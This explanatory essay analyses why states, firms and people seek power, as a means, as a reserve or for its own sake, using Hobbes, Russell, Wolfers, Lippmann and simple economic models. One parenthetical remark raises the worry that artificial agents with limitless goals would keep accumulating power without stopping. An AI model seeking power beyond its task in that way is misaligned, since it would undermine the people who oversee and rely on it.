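# Why actors seek power: as a means, as a reserve or for its own sake, and how the motive sets how much they seek

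## The three motives and what is meant by intensity

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes one wants. Households, firms, political parties and governments all try to get more of it, and philosophers, political scientists and economists have long disagreed about why. Artificial intelligence researchers have more recently joined the debate, asking whether machines would seek power too. The disagreement matters in practice because an actor's reason for wanting power plausibly affects how much it tries to get, what it will sacrifice to get it, and whether it ever has enough.

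A hypothetical seventy-year-old shipowner has $900 million, spends perhaps $3 million a year, and puts nearly everything else she earns into more ships, port leases and stakes in rival lines. Why does she keep expanding her business?

A shipowner may seek power for any of three motives. She may want it as a means to another goal, such as building hospitals across the islands where she grew up, which she reckons will take $2 billion and the goodwill of three governments. She may want it as a reserve, beyond what she expects to need, because she cannot predict whether freight rates will collapse, wars will close canals or creditors will panic. Or she may want it as an end in itself. She enjoys having port authorities telephone her before they change their fees, and she would still enjoy it if the calls never earned her any money.

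A reserve is strictly also a means, since an actor holds it to protect other things she cares about. It has a separate name because actors reason differently about how much of it they need. An actor who knows that the hospitals she wants to fund cost $2 billion can work out when she has enough, but one guarding against a slump can't if she doesn't know how deep it will be.

Real people behave somewhat like her. Carroll's *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (2000) starts from the finding that households with higher lifetime incomes save a larger share of that income. He argued that models in which wealth serves only to pay for future consumption, by the household or its heirs, cannot explain how much the very richest save. He concluded that in the simplest model that fits the facts, people either treat accumulation as an end in itself or get something, such as power, from wealth they don't spend.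 A person who saves for the sake of influence might still want that influence for any of the three reasons, or for a mixture of them.

All of this concerns what moves people, not what ought to move them. Brink (2010), in *Is it wrong to want power, just for the sake of power?*, gave the common view that power resembles money, good only for what it lets us do, and added that if this is right, valuing power for its own sake is inappropriate. Spykman (1942), in *America's Strategy in World Politics*, likewise held that, ethically, power can only be a means. Both claims could be correct and the shipowner could still love power for itself, because people can be mistaken about what to value.

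### What counts as power

The ability to bring about wanted outcomes is a broad definition of power. Russell (1938), in *Power*, was similarly broad, describing the love of power, in its widest sense, as the desire to be able to produce intended effects on the outer world, "whether human or non-human". The political scientist Arnold Wolfers (1951), in *The Pole of Power and the Pole of Indifference*, used a much narrower definition, the ability to coerce or, more precisely, "to inflict deprivations on others". He excluded influence that works by handing out benefits because people do not ordinarily condemn it as "power politics". *Allure of Power* (2025), an economics experiment, defines power as the ability to determine the outcomes of others, which falls somewhere between the two.

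The definitions differ on what counts as power in the shipowner's case. If she refuses to carry a port's grain until the port lowers its fees, she exercises power under all of them. If she pays for a hospital, she determines other people's outcomes but deprives nobody of anything, so Wolfers would not count it as power. If she fits better engines to her ships, the gain counts as power only under Russell's definition.

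The choice of definition affects who counts as seeking power. On Wolfers's definition, a philanthropist who works entirely through gifts does not seek power, and those who do seek it look more sinister. Russell's broader definition includes the philanthropist, which makes power-seekers look less sinister. Russell observed that anyone who loves their neighbour will wish for the power to make that neighbour happy, so condemning all love of power means condemning love of one's neighbour too. The broad sense is better for a question about motives in general because it doesn't settle in advance which goals power may serve. From here on, "power" without qualification has the broad sense, and "the ability to coerce" refers to power in Wolfers's sense.

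Power also differs from the things people accumulate to get it. *The Concept of Power in the Study of International Relations* (Holsti, 1964) illustrates this with a bank robbery. An unarmed man asks the clerk for all her money, and she refuses. He comes back with a pistol, and she hands it over. The pistol is a capability, an instrument for getting his way, and is distinct from his influence over the clerk. A toy pistol would have worked just as well if she had believed it was real. The hulls, leases and cash that the shipowner's accountant can count are also capabilities. How much power they give the shipowner depends on what she wants done and who stands in the way. As Holsti put it, "Capability is always the capability to do something". So we can't fully say how much power someone has without saying what it is for, which is a slight problem for anyone who claims to want only power.

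Holsti thought that power as a quantity has meaning only in comparison with others. If A can get B to do something and B cannot get A to do a similar thing, A has more power than B in that matter. This seems right for governments trying to get their way with other governments, but it fits the broad sense of power less well. The better engines let the shipowner do more than she could before without reducing what any other line can do, at least until she uses them to undercut one. If her line and another want the same berth, however, her wealth matters only in comparison with her rival's. Power measured this way is relative power, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

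Even among states, which measure applies depends on the outcome they want. Wolfers cited William Fox, another student of international politics, who distinguished a quest for security ("power not to be coerced") from a quest for domination ("power to coerce"). Fox thought it at least conceivable that all states could become more secure at the same time, whereas they could hardly all dominate one another.

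### Three quantities behind one word

The "intensity" of power-seeking covers at least three things, and someone who says that one politician wants power more than another could mean any of them. The first is the amount sought, which is how much more power the actor is currently trying to get. The second is the most the actor would give up, in money, time, safety, friendships or principles, to obtain a given amount of power. The third is the stopping point, the amount of power beyond which more is not worth what the actor would have to give up for it.

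How much power an actor wants in total, how much it would give up to get it, and how much it seeks now can vary separately. A small country may be ready to spend a third of its income to hold one mountain pass, yet not want the next valley even as a gift. A local notable may accept every committee seat offered, and would take fifty more, but would not give up a weekend for any of them. A young official who means to be president may seek no power this year because she is waiting for the minister to retire. Which of the three wants power most depends on which quantity is meant.

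In economics, the expected value of something uncertain is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a spare ship would save the shipowner $50 million if a canal closes and would be useless otherwise, and the chance of closure is one in ten. The ship's expected value to her is $5 million. This is an average over the possible results, so she will never receive that exact sum.

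Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit beyond what an actor already has. It can differ a lot from the average cost per unit, and it often rises, because a buyer starts with the sellers who are willing to sell cheaply, and the last rival resists selling.

Now give her four shipping lines that she might buy, in this order (the figures are made up, in millions of dollars):

| Purchase | Adds to expected value | Marginal cost |
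|---|---|---|
| First line | 90 | 30 |
| Second line | 60 | 35 |
| Third line | 40 | 45 |
| Fourth line | 25 | 70 |

She buys two lines and stops because the third would bring her 40 and cost her 45. She would pay up to 150 for the two together but pays 65. An onlooker who sees only the price she paid learns that she valued the lines at 65 or more, and could easily underestimate how much she wanted them.

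In symbols, let $V(x)$ be the expected value to an actor of holding an amount $x$ of power, measured in the same units as the cost $C(x)$ of getting it. Willingness to pay for a move from $x$ to $y$ is $V(y)-V(x)$. In a simple case like this one, where each further unit is worth less and costs more than the one before, the stopping point is the $x$ at which the next unit would add less to $V$ than to $C$. The motive affects $V$, but much of $C$ depends on sellers, rivals and laws, so a stopping point never depends on motive alone. If the third line ran into trouble and its price fell to 35, she would buy it without any change in her character.

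Elsewhere in *Power* Russell called the desires for power and glory "insatiable and infinite", and said that people who have little of either are wrong to think a little more would satisfy them. If that is true of somebody, $V$ never goes flat, and she would always rather have more than less. But she may still be unwilling to do much to get more. If the next increment is worth a dollar to her and costs $70 million, she stops there, still unsatisfied.

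### Where the division comes from

Thomas Hobbes identified most of these ideas in *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 10 he defined a man's power as his present means to obtain some future apparent good, so power is a means by definition. Chapter 11 contains his famous line about "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death. In the next sentence he explains that a man may seek more power because he cannot otherwise make sure of the means to live well that he has now, and not always because he hopes for greater delight or cannot be content with moderate power. This is the reserve motive, and it can make even people of modest tastes restless. Out of context, the line sounds like a remark about greed, and the words "not always" do allow for greedy people too.

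In chapter 13 Hobbes listed three causes of quarrel: competition, distrust and glory. He said that they lead men to attack for gain, for safety and for reputation. These only partly match the three motives. Gain fits power as a means well enough, and safety fits power as a reserve, but reputation is a poor match for power as an end in itself, because a reputation for power is useful. As Hobbes said in chapter 10, it attracts followers who need protection. Hans Morgenthau, the most prominent American realist of the years after 1945 (realists explain world politics by the struggle for power), took a similar view. According to Wolfers, he held that prestige is rarely an end in itself and mostly serves to keep or acquire power.

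Hobbes offers a better match elsewhere in chapter 13, where he mentions people who take pleasure in contemplating their own power in acts of conquest, and who pursue conquest further than their security requires. He identifies their taste for power by how far they go beyond that requirement, so he already ties the motive to the point at which people stop.

Russell distinguished power as a means from power as an end more clearly than Hobbes had. In his account, a person who wants power as a means first has some other desire and then wants a position from which to satisfy it, like a politician who enters public life to get certain measures passed. A person who wants power as an end chooses objectives by whether they are likely to bring power, like a politician who adopts whatever programme looks most likely to bring him personal success. Russell describes only these two types in this passage.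 Hobbes supplies a third, the man who seeks power because he cannot be sure of keeping what he has.

Wolfers's article, published in *World Politics* in October 1951 and reprinted in his 1962 book *Discord and Collaboration*, examines the long quarrel between realists and the idealists who, like Woodrow Wilson, hoped to leave power politics behind. Wolfers was wary of assuming that every actor wants the same thing. He quoted Harold Lasswell and Abraham Kaplan, who had written in 1950 that no single value is dominant everywhere and that one has to find out case by case what a group or person values. He also cited the journalist Walter Lippmann's advice that a nation keep a surplus of power in reserve. He noted that "states" is only shorthand for the real actors, which are groups of decision-makers that include statesmen, legislators, lobbyists and ordinary citizens. The same arsenal can therefore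 be insurance to the general who asks for it, a bargaining chip to the diplomat and a source of pride to the president.

Other writers of the period distinguished less carefully between means and end. Ash (1951), in *An Analysis of Power, with Special Reference to International Politics*, treated power as the generalized end of politics because it is a means to innumerable other ends. If power helps with nearly everything, people will seek it whatever else they want, and to an observer it will look like their goal. Holsti complained that Morgenthau also blurred the distinction, sometimes implying that power is a major goal of policy, or even the motive behind it, and elsewhere calling it a means. Holsti himself thought influence was instrumental for most governments, "just like money", though some may seek it for its own sake.

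Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism (which explains state behavior by the structure of the international system), read Morgenthau less charitably. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz (1988) wrote that Morgenthau saw power as an end in itself, and that when nations acted on other considerations, Morgenthau declared that their actions were not "of a political nature". If that reading is fair, no counterexample could refute Morgenthau's claim, because his definition of politics excludes every apparent exception. Wolfers had already objected to such definitions because they require calling a single foreign policy political in one respect and nonpolitical in all others.

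Waltz saw power as a possibly useful means, and held that states run risks when they have too much of it as well as when they have too little. He described Morgenthau's "rational" statesman as forever striving to accumulate more. A statesman who followed Waltz would at some point have enough, and that point would depend on what he needed the power for.

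## Power as a means: the goal sets the demand

People who think of power as a means believe that most actors who seek power want it for what they can do with it, so how much they want depends on what they are trying to do. Suppose the three island governments announce that they will build the shipowner's hospitals themselves, out of taxes. If she bought ships and port leases only to get hospitals built, she has no reason to buy more and might as well sell the ones she has.

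This view is attractive partly because it assumes little. Russell pointed out that every desire a person cannot satisfy at once brings a wish for the ability to satisfy it. Nearly everyone has such desires, so nearly everyone has a reason to want some power, and we don't need a separate appetite for power to explain why. According to the sociologist Dennis Wrong, the idea of such an appetite (a "power drive", or even a "lust for power") has deep roots in Western political thought. Some people may have one, but an appetite that everybody has can't by itself explain why some actors seek much more power than others, or why the same actor seeks a great deal in one place and none in another.

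Differences in goals easily explain why some states seek little influence over others. In Holsti's example, Iceland had little need to influence Uganda's policies in 1964 because the two countries had little to do with each other beyond limited trade. The United States between 1925 and 1930 is a harder case because it had the resources for plenty of influence. Holsti ranked seven major countries for those years, first by resources such as food, iron, coal and petroleum, and then by how far they could change what other states did. The United States came first in resources but last in influence, while France came fourth in resources and first in influence.

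Holsti meant this as a warning against inferring influence from a list of assets, but it is also roughly what we would expect if countries turn wealth into influence only when they want something from others. Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, wrote that for a long time no enemy was likely to attack the United States, so the country could give security little thought and be no worse off. France, by contrast, came out of the First World War demanding extra guarantees of its security. Holsti's case is only suggestive, since he based the influence ranking on his own reading of diplomatic history, and a government can also lack influence because its diplomats are clumsy.

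Russell's distinction between the two kinds of politician gives a test for individuals, which is whether the goal or the wish for power came first. A councillor might campaign for a flood wall and then learn that voters would rather have cheaper parking. If she entered politics to get the wall built, she will look for another way to do it, perhaps by lending her votes to a rival who will build it. If she wanted the seat, she will soon campaign for cheaper parking instead.

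The test is not conclusive, because a councillor who cares only about the wall might also campaign on parking, win, and then build the wall. We would have to see what she does with the seat. Actors also scale back their goals to what they can achieve. Holsti observed that what a government tries to do depends partly on the resources it finds available. Such actors may still be seeking power as a means, because dropping a goal that is out of reach is different from adopting one because it would bring power.

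### Wolfers's goals and poles

In his 1951 article, Wolfers sorted the goals of states into three groups. A state pursues self-extension when it wants something it does not have, such as territory or a change in the existing order. It pursues self-preservation when it wants to keep what it has. It pursues self-abnegation when it puts a goal such as peace or the good of other peoples ahead of the national interest.

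Self-extension and self-preservation are easy to confuse because governments like to call both "security". Wolfers's example was Nazi Germany, which nobody would have called more secure as its conquests became more likely to succeed. He connected self-extension with the sense of injustice, not just greed, and warned that satisfied countries delude themselves if they fail to understand why others demand change. Self-abnegation isn't always noble. The historian Charles Beard had argued that powerful groups constantly pass off their own interests as the nation's, and Wolfers remarked that if Beard was right, most countries practise self-abnegation most of the time without meaning to, and still survive.

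At one extreme in the article's title, the pole of power, a state seeks all the power it can get, as every state would in a world where each was the enemy of all the others except its allies. At the other, the pole of indifference, a state hardly cares about power, by which Wolfers meant the ability to coerce. He expected states to fall at different points between the poles because they want different things. A state bent on self-extension usually needs the most power, since whoever holds what it wants will probably resist. One bent on self-preservation needs enough to meet the threats it faces, which may be a lot or very little. Self-abnegation usually calls for the least, although a government that means to liberate other peoples by force will still need an army. Wolfers also cited Max Weber, who thought great powers are often very expansive but "not necessarily and not always".

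In his 1952 article, Wolfers applied the same reasoning to self-preservation. He argued that nations find security efforts a burden and so keep them at the lowest level they consider adequate. He cited the history of parliamentary debates on arms spending. Even when everyone agreed that more arms would bring more security, voters and legislators often balked at the taxes or the cuts in social benefits. Past a certain point, he wrote, the gain in security no longer makes up for the cost of getting it.

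Where that point lies depends on how much a nation is trying to protect. Wolfers thought that survival had seldom been at stake, at least for the major powers, and that they worried mostly about rank, respect, possessions and special privileges. A government that wants to protect foreign investments and vaguely bounded "regions of special interest" will need more power than one that wants only to keep its own territory. Governments can also choose to protect less. Wolfers saw little sign in 1952 that Britain was strengthening Hong Kong's defences, although people had once regarded colonies as part of the national territory. He called the link between effort and the range of protected values "a fair guess", which seems about right, since he supported it with well-chosen cases but no measurements.

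An important exception is that states under grave threat may all arm heavily, whatever their long-term goals, because a conquered state can't pursue much of anything. Wolfers illustrated this in *Discord and Collaboration* with two houses. Nearly everyone runs for the exits of a house on fire, whatever their temperament, but when a house is merely overheated, some people open the windows and others don't care. Threatened states still seek power as a means, but differences between their goals are harder to see in a crisis.

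### How much power a goal is worth

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what "the goal sets the demand" implies. Each unit of power costs 1, and the actor measures the value of its goal in the same currency and knows exactly how much each unit will help.

Some goals, such as winning a vote, are all-or-nothing. If such a goal is worth $V$ and takes exactly 100 units of power, an actor with 99 units gets nothing, and a 101st unit is useless.

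If $V = 90$, the actor buys no power, because it would have to spend 100 to gain 90. If $V = 1{,}000$, it buys 100 units. If $V = 10{,}000$, the goal is ten times as valuable, but the actor still buys only 100 units.

The most it would pay has changed, however. An actor with $V = 1{,}000$ would pay up to 10 each for the 100 units, and one with $V = 10{,}000$ would pay up to 100 each. If rivals push the price up to 20, the first gives up and the second still buys. So we learn very little about how much an actor cares about an all-or-nothing goal from the amount of power it holds, and more from what it does when power gets expensive.

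Many goals allow partial success. A charity that vaccinates children doesn't fail completely if it misses a village. Suppose that $P$ units of power are worth

$$V\left(1 - e^{-P/50}\right)$$

to the actor, where $e$ is about 2.718. With no power the actor achieves nothing, and every further 50 units close about 63% of whatever gap remains. It can get as near to complete success as it likes without quite reaching it.

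The next unit of power is worth $(V/50)e^{-P/50}$. The actor should keep buying until this falls to 1, the price of a unit, which gives a best amount of

$$P^* = 50\ln(V/50)$$

for any $V$ above 50. At $V = 1{,}000$ this is about 150 units, enough to achieve 95% of the goal. At $V = 10{,}000$ it is about 265 units, enough for 99.5%. The more valuable goal does now lead to more power, but not by much. Multiplying the value by ten always adds about 115 units, because all that the extra power can do is close an ever smaller gap.

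How hard a goal is can affect the best amount of power more than how valuable it is. If we replace the 50 in the formula with 200, so that each unit accomplishes less, the best amount at $V = 1{,}000$ rises from 150 to about 322, a larger increase than we get from making the goal ten times as valuable.

Both of these goals are satiable, meaning an actor can fully or almost fully achieve them with limited resources. Other goals have no upper limit. A missionary order may think each additional convert is worth as much as the last, and never expect to run out of people to convert. To compare this fairly with the graded goal, let every unit of power be worth about $V/50$, which was the value of the first unit there. Since complete success is impossible here, $V$ no longer stands for its value and measures only how much the actor cares.

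If $V = 90$, each unit returns 1.8 and costs 1. The actor should keep buying units without limit as long as each one returns more than it costs.

It is the combination of no limit and no diminishing returns that does this. If the goal has no limit but later units help less, say with a total value of $V\ln(1 + P/50)$, the actor stops at $V - 50$ units. Here are all four cases:

| Kind of goal | Units bought at V = 90 | At V = 1,000 | At V = 10,000 |
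|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, needs 100 units | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Graded and satiable | 29 | 150 | 265 |
| No limit, diminishing returns | 40 | 950 | 9,950 |
| No limit, constant returns | no stopping point | no stopping point | no stopping point |

The bottom left cell is the surprising one. Of two actors that don't value power for its own sake, one that cares only mildly about a limitless goal will try to get more power than one that cares enormously about a satiable goal.

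In practice something will stop the actor in the bottom row. It may run out of money, or the price may rise as it buys. If the next unit costs $1 + P/1{,}000$ instead of 1, the actor with $V = 90$ stops at 800 units and the one with $V = 1{,}000$ at 19,000, but the limit then comes from sellers and rivals.

So wanting power only as a means does not guarantee moderation. Wolfers noticed something similar among statesmen. Some, he wrote, regard any degree of security as too small a goal and will accept more danger in order to gain something new. He put "mad Caesars" who want conquest and glory at any price in this group, and alongside them he put idealists who would plunge their country into war to spread its ideology. The idealist may be entirely sincere in wanting power only for the sake of others. This is little comfort to the neighbours if there are always more people to liberate. (Some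 people who worry about artificial agents have the same concern about machines with limitless goals.)

A goal that starts out modest can also grow. Wolfers described how governments acquire bases and security zones to protect what they already have, and then come to regard them as possessions that need protecting too. He said that this process, taken to its logical conclusion, ends only at world domination. In the model, this is like an actor that acquired its 100 units and then found that it needed 120 to protect them.

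### Other ways to get the same thing

An actor that wants power as a means should be willing to do without it if something else works as well and takes fewer resources. Under the broad definition of power, persuasion and trade are ways of exercising power, so they are substitutes for the ability to coerce rather than for power as a whole. An alliance is a substitute for an actor building up its own power.

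If the actor in the earlier example could reach its all-or-nothing goal, worth 10,000, through a negotiated settlement that costs 30, it would pay at most 30 for the 100 units of coercive power that would do the same job. Those units cost 100, so it would buy none. The goal is as valuable as before, but the cheapest alternative limits what the actor will pay for power. We should therefore be careful about inferring a government's goals from its arsenal, because a government with a small army may care a great deal about its goals but have neighbours who are willing to settle.

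Alliances affect the graded goal in a similar way. If an ally reliably contributes 60 units, the actor with $V = 1{,}000$ acquires 90 units itself instead of 150. Holsti thought that small states in particular could increase their influence by winning commitments of support from others, and Wrong makes the related point that organised groups can achieve goals far beyond the capacities of individuals. But allies have goals of their own, and an actor that doubts them will want to hold some of those 60 units itself.

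Governments seem to use substitutes most of the time. Holsti estimated that probably more than ninety per cent of relations between states rest on simple persuasion, mostly about minor technical matters that never reach the newspapers. When persuasion fails, governments can offer rewards, such as lower tariffs or more aid, before they turn to threats. Holsti thought force had been more common in earlier periods partly because governments had fewer other instruments, and that new technology had supplied some. He also quoted the French diplomat François de Callières, who advised princes to exhaust reason and persuasion before using arms, and to offer benefits as well. Callières thought conferring benefits was one of the surest ways for a prince to secure and increase his power, so even a prince who loved power for itself might follow his advice.

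But minor technical matters are an easy test. Wolfers found that states facing serious threats to their security had usually relied on coercive power, and that Denmark, which had disarmed completely, was an exception even among small countries. He thought substitutes for coercive power could work. A weak country's best option might be to convince its stronger neighbours that they could trust its neutrality, and where an opponent was open to influence, talking it out of its aggressive aims was the cheapest and most effective policy. But he called the actual contribution of legal procedures and moral appeals disappointingly modest.

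People who agree about a goal can still disagree about which means will achieve it. In 1919 the French wanted security against another German attack and thought that only lasting military superiority would provide it. Woodrow Wilson wanted the same thing but put more hope in fair treatment of the defeated Germans. An observer comparing how much coercive power each asked for might have concluded that they had different goals, although they mainly disagreed about how to achieve the same one.

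### Power beyond any visible use

The obvious objection to the view that power is only a means is that many actors keep accumulating it long after they have any use for it. Carroll's very rich households save more than they or their heirs seem likely to spend, and the shipowner could live as she does now for three hundred years without earning another dollar.

Sometimes power that looks idle is already in use. Holsti's bank robber got his money without firing a shot, and an army that never fights may be the reason nobody attacks. Anyone who counts only the occasions when an owner exercises power will miss these uses.

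An actor that needs 100 units of power and has collected 60 can't use them yet, so to an outsider it looks just like a hoarder. The shipowner has less than half of what she thinks the hospitals will cost. Until she has the rest, her fleet will grow every year and the islands will still have no hospitals. If her real goal is limitless (perhaps she wants hospitals everywhere), she may keep accumulating until she dies, without ever having wanted a ship for its own sake.

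These replies are plausible, but they are a little too easy to make. An ingenious defender can think of a goal that would justify almost any hoard, and we learn little about a particular hoard from a view that fits every possible one. The defender should have to name the goal in advance and say how much power it takes. If the hospitals open and the shipowner buys another shipping line the following week, perhaps she had a second goal that nobody knew about. If she buys yet another after achieving the second goal and the third, it becomes more likely that she just likes owning them.

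The actors in the model knew that they needed 100 units. An actor that might need either 100 or 300, and can't find out which until it is too late to get more, has a good reason to hold power that it will probably never use, even if it has no hidden goal.

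## Power as a reserve: not knowing how much will be needed

Suppose an actor's goal is equally likely to require 100 or 300 units of power, an average of 200. The goal is all-or-nothing and worth 1,000, and each unit costs 1. With 100 units, the actor has an even chance of success and an expected gain of 400 (half of 1,000, minus the 100 spent). With 300 units, it is certain to succeed and gains 700. So it should buy 300, although half the time it will turn out not to have needed 200 of them.

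Extra units can be worth buying even if they turn out not to be needed, just as lifeboats are worth carrying on a ship that reaches port. But a surplus isn't always worth having. If the goal is worth only 300, buying 100 units gains 50 on average and buying 300 gains nothing, so the actor should buy 100 and accept the risk that they won't be enough.

### Lippmann's comfortable surplus

The best-known advice to hold a surplus comes from Lippmann's 1943 book *U.S. Foreign Policy*. He wrote that foreign policy consists in balancing a nation's commitments and its power, "with a comfortable surplus of power in reserve". Wolfers quoted this and the next sentence, in which Lippmann says the true statesman is constantly preoccupied with achieving and maintaining that balance.

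Classics of Strategy's *Walter Lippmann, U.S. Foreign Policy* reproduces the definitions that go with Lippmann's advice. He defined a commitment as an obligation outside the continental United States that the country may eventually have to go to war to meet. He defined power as the force necessary to prevent such a war or win it, so he meant the ability to coerce. He included force that the country could mobilise at home, so a surplus need not be a standing army.

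According to *Beyond the American Century*, a study of Lippmann's strategic thought, Lippmann feared that the United States would become insolvent, meaning that it would have more interests than it could protect. It had acquired interests across almost forty per cent of the earth's land surface. It had taken on commitments in the western Pacific after the war with Spain, but then conceded naval superiority in Asian waters to Japan and declined to put adequate forces in the Philippines. Huntington (1987), in *Coping with the Lippmann Gap*, took up Lippmann's further claim that insolvency causes deep political dissension at home.

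A government whose commitments exceed its power can acquire more power or give up some commitments. Lippmann's advice is therefore partly to promise less, since a government that drops an obligation it can't meet may gain a comfortable surplus of power without adding to its forces.

The case for a surplus, rather than an exact match, is that having too little force is much worse than having too much. A government with ten per cent more force than it needed has wasted some money, while one with ten per cent less may have lost a war. But Lippmann's word "comfortable" doesn't specify how large the surplus should be, and people who agree with him in principle can disagree a great deal about the amount. *Beyond the American Century* argues that Lippmann himself overrated some dangers. In one common wartime scenario, a German army crossed from West Africa to Brazil and attacked the United States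 from there. Sceptics pointed out that in Brazil the army would be as far from the United States as it had been in Europe, with jungles and mountains still to cross. If they were right, any force held in reserve against that attack was unnecessary, because the attack wasn't going to happen.

### Security by degrees

In his 1952 article, Wolfers treated security as something a nation can have more or less of, like wealth. He distinguished objective security, the absence of threats to what a nation has, from subjective security, the absence of fear. A nation's fear may not match the threats it faces, and nobody can tell in advance whether it does because nobody can measure the chance of a future attack. When France asked for more guarantees after the First World War, other members of the League of Nations suspected hysteria and wanted an objective assessment of how secure France was.

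Governments with the same goals and the same neighbours may therefore hold very different reserves. Wolfers suspected that the nations most sensitive to threats are those that have recently been attacked or have suddenly lost long-standing security. He offered this as a hypothesis to investigate.

A frightened government can also be dangerous. France was broadly satisfied with the existing order in 1923, but it occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, to make itself more secure. Wolfers took this as a warning not to assume that nations that want to keep things as they are must be peace-loving.

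Wolfers thought absolute security was impossible unless a country could dominate the world, and that even then its fears would turn inward and probably grow. He therefore expected governments to settle for less. But he also quoted James Burnham, who argued in 1947 that in the atomic age there could be no security short of world empire. A government that believed this would find it hard to stop seeking power before then.

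### What an actor may not know

It helps to separate three kinds of uncertainty.

An actor may not know how much power a known goal will take. The shipowner expects her hospitals to cost $2 billion, but builders' estimates are often wrong, and one of the three governments may turn hostile.

An actor may not know what it will want later. The shipowner could lose interest in hospitals at seventy-five and decide to save the islands' reefs. Wolfers gave the example of the Yalta conference of 1945, where American leaders were so preoccupied with security against the countries they were fighting that they failed, or refused, to consider security against the Soviet Union. A reserve that is useful only against a current enemy may not help if a different one emerges.

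An actor may also not know whether it can get more power when it needs it. Banks that compete to lend to a shipping line in a good year may refuse it a loan during a financial panic, which is one reason companies hold cash.

### How much to hold

We can use the last section's model to see how much the first kind of uncertainty matters. The goal is again all-or-nothing and worth $V$, and a unit of power costs 1, but the actor must now buy power before it learns how much it needs. Suppose the need follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of $s$, so that it falls within $s$ of 100 about two-thirds of the time.

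An extra unit makes a difference only if it turns out to be the one that tips the balance. Going from 109 units to 110 matters only if the need falls between those two numbers, and the chance of this is roughly the height of the bell curve there. The extra unit is worth $V$ times that height, so the actor keeps buying until

$$\frac{V}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(P-100)^2/2s^2} = 1,$$

which gives a best amount of

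$$P^* = 100 + s\sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac{V}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\right)}.$$

The first few dozen units are almost worthless on their own, because the need is very unlikely to be that low. The actor has to acquire them to reach the useful ones, so we must also check that the whole reserve is worth acquiring.

| Value of the goal | Spread of the need | Units bought | Chance that they are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
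| 1,000 | 0 (need known) | 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 127 | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 135 | 99.97% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 149 | 99.3% |
| 130 | 10 | 118 | 96.5% |
| 130 | 20 | 0 | – |

If the goal is worth 1,000 and the spread is 10, making the goal ten times as valuable adds 8 units, while doubling the spread adds 22. In this example, an actor that holds 149 units instead of 127 is only less sure how much its goal will take, but an onlooker might conclude that it cares more about the goal or is greedier.

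The last two rows show the opposite effect. With a spread of 10, an actor whose goal is worth 130 buys 118 units and comes out about 7 ahead on average. With a spread of 20, its best option would be to buy about 128 units for a 92% chance of success. That chance is worth only 119, less than the units themselves, so the actor gives up. If the need is known to be 100, any goal worth more than 100 is worth pursuing. With a spread of 10, the goal must be worth more than about 122, and with a spread of 20, more than about 139.

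So uncertainty leads actors that care a lot about their goals to seek more power, but it can lead lukewarm ones to give up. Something like this may have happened in Western Europe in 1952, when, according to Wolfers, many people argued that rearmament would destroy too much of what they cherished to be justified, even with national independence at stake.

The actor holds a reserve because falling one unit short would mean missing the whole goal. It cares only about average outcomes, so the calculation doesn't depend on it being anxious.

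This result depends heavily on the bell curve, however, which makes extreme needs very rare. Suppose instead that the need is never below 50 and that the chance of its exceeding any higher level $x$ is $(50/x)^2$. The mean is still 100, but one time in a hundred the need is above 500. An actor whose goal is worth 1,000 now buys 171 units, and one whose goal is worth 10,000 buys 368. The more valuable goal more than doubles the purchase, whereas under the bell curve raising the goal's value hardly changed it.

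This seems to me the right way to read the difference between Wolfers and Burnham.

One expected that needs would stay within limits a government could afford to cover, and the other saw no upper limit. Both versions of the model also assume that the need stays the same while the actor buys, which is false if rivals arm in response.

### Prudence and the fear of risk

Economists have studied reserves most closely in households. Carroll and Kimball (2006), in *Precautionary Saving and Precautionary Wealth*, define precautionary saving as the extra saving that results from knowing that future income is risky. Leland (1968), in *Saving and Uncertainty*, showed that disliking risk is not enough to make people save more when their future income becomes riskier.

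Two hypothetical households each earn 20 this year and have an equal chance of earning 10 or 30 next year. They earn no interest on savings and care equally about both years. How much each saves depends on how much it values one more unit of spending, which economists call marginal utility.

In the first household, the value of an extra unit falls in a straight line, from 80 when the household spends 10, to 60 when it spends 20, to 40 when it spends 30. Next year's average value is 60, the same as this year's, so the household gains nothing by moving money from one year to the next. In the second household, an extra unit is worth 1 divided by what the household already spends. Next year's average value is the average of 1/10 and 1/30, which is 1/15. This is more than this year's 1/20, so the household saves, and the best amount to save is about 2.2.

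Both households dislike risk, and either would give something up for a guaranteed 20 next year. Only the second saves to prepare for the risk, because its marginal utility rises faster and faster as spending falls. A bad year therefore raises the value of an extra unit of spending by more than a good year lowers it.

In 1990 Miles Kimball named this property prudence and measured it by $-u'''/u''$, where $u$ is the utility of spending and the primes mark derivatives. (The usual measure of risk aversion is $-u''/u'$.) He described prudence as "the propensity to prepare and forearm oneself", according to *Do Non-Prudent Consumers Ever Engage in Precautionary Saving?* (Ventura and Horioka, 2025).

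The graded goal in the last section has the same curved shape. In that example, the goal was worth 1,000, and the actor acquired 90 units of power because an ally reliably contributed another 60. If the ally's contribution still averages 60 but follows a bell curve with a spread of 30, the actor should acquire about 99. The extra 9 units are a reserve against the ally's unreliability, and this reserve grows with the square of the spread.

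Some evidence suggests that disliking risk and preparing for it are different traits in real people. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, had 658 young people at four German schools choose between sure sums and lotteries for real money, then asked about their lives. Prudence was related to their financial decisions and to health behaviour such as smoking, drinking and obsessive smartphone use. Risk aversion, as measured in the experiment, was related to neither. The participants reported their own behaviour, and none of it had much to do with power, so the study supports the distinction but doesn't show how prudent people behave in politics.

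Ventura and Horioka point out that many risks, such as unemployment or illness, have only a downside, and prove that a consumer who dislikes risk will save against these even without being prudent. In their example, a consumer with linear marginal utility is due to receive 20 in each of two years but has a one-half chance of losing all of the second 20, and she saves 5 in the first year.

But she would also save 5 if she knew for certain that she would have 10 next year, because this would let her spend 15 in both years. All of her saving covers the loss she expects on average, and none covers uncertainty about its size, so it isn't a reserve in the sense used here. Ventura and Horioka acknowledge that a fall in expected income drives this kind of saving. They also give an example in which a consumer without prudence saves in response to a risk that doesn't change her average income, but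 it relies on her being able to insure herself completely by trading another asset.

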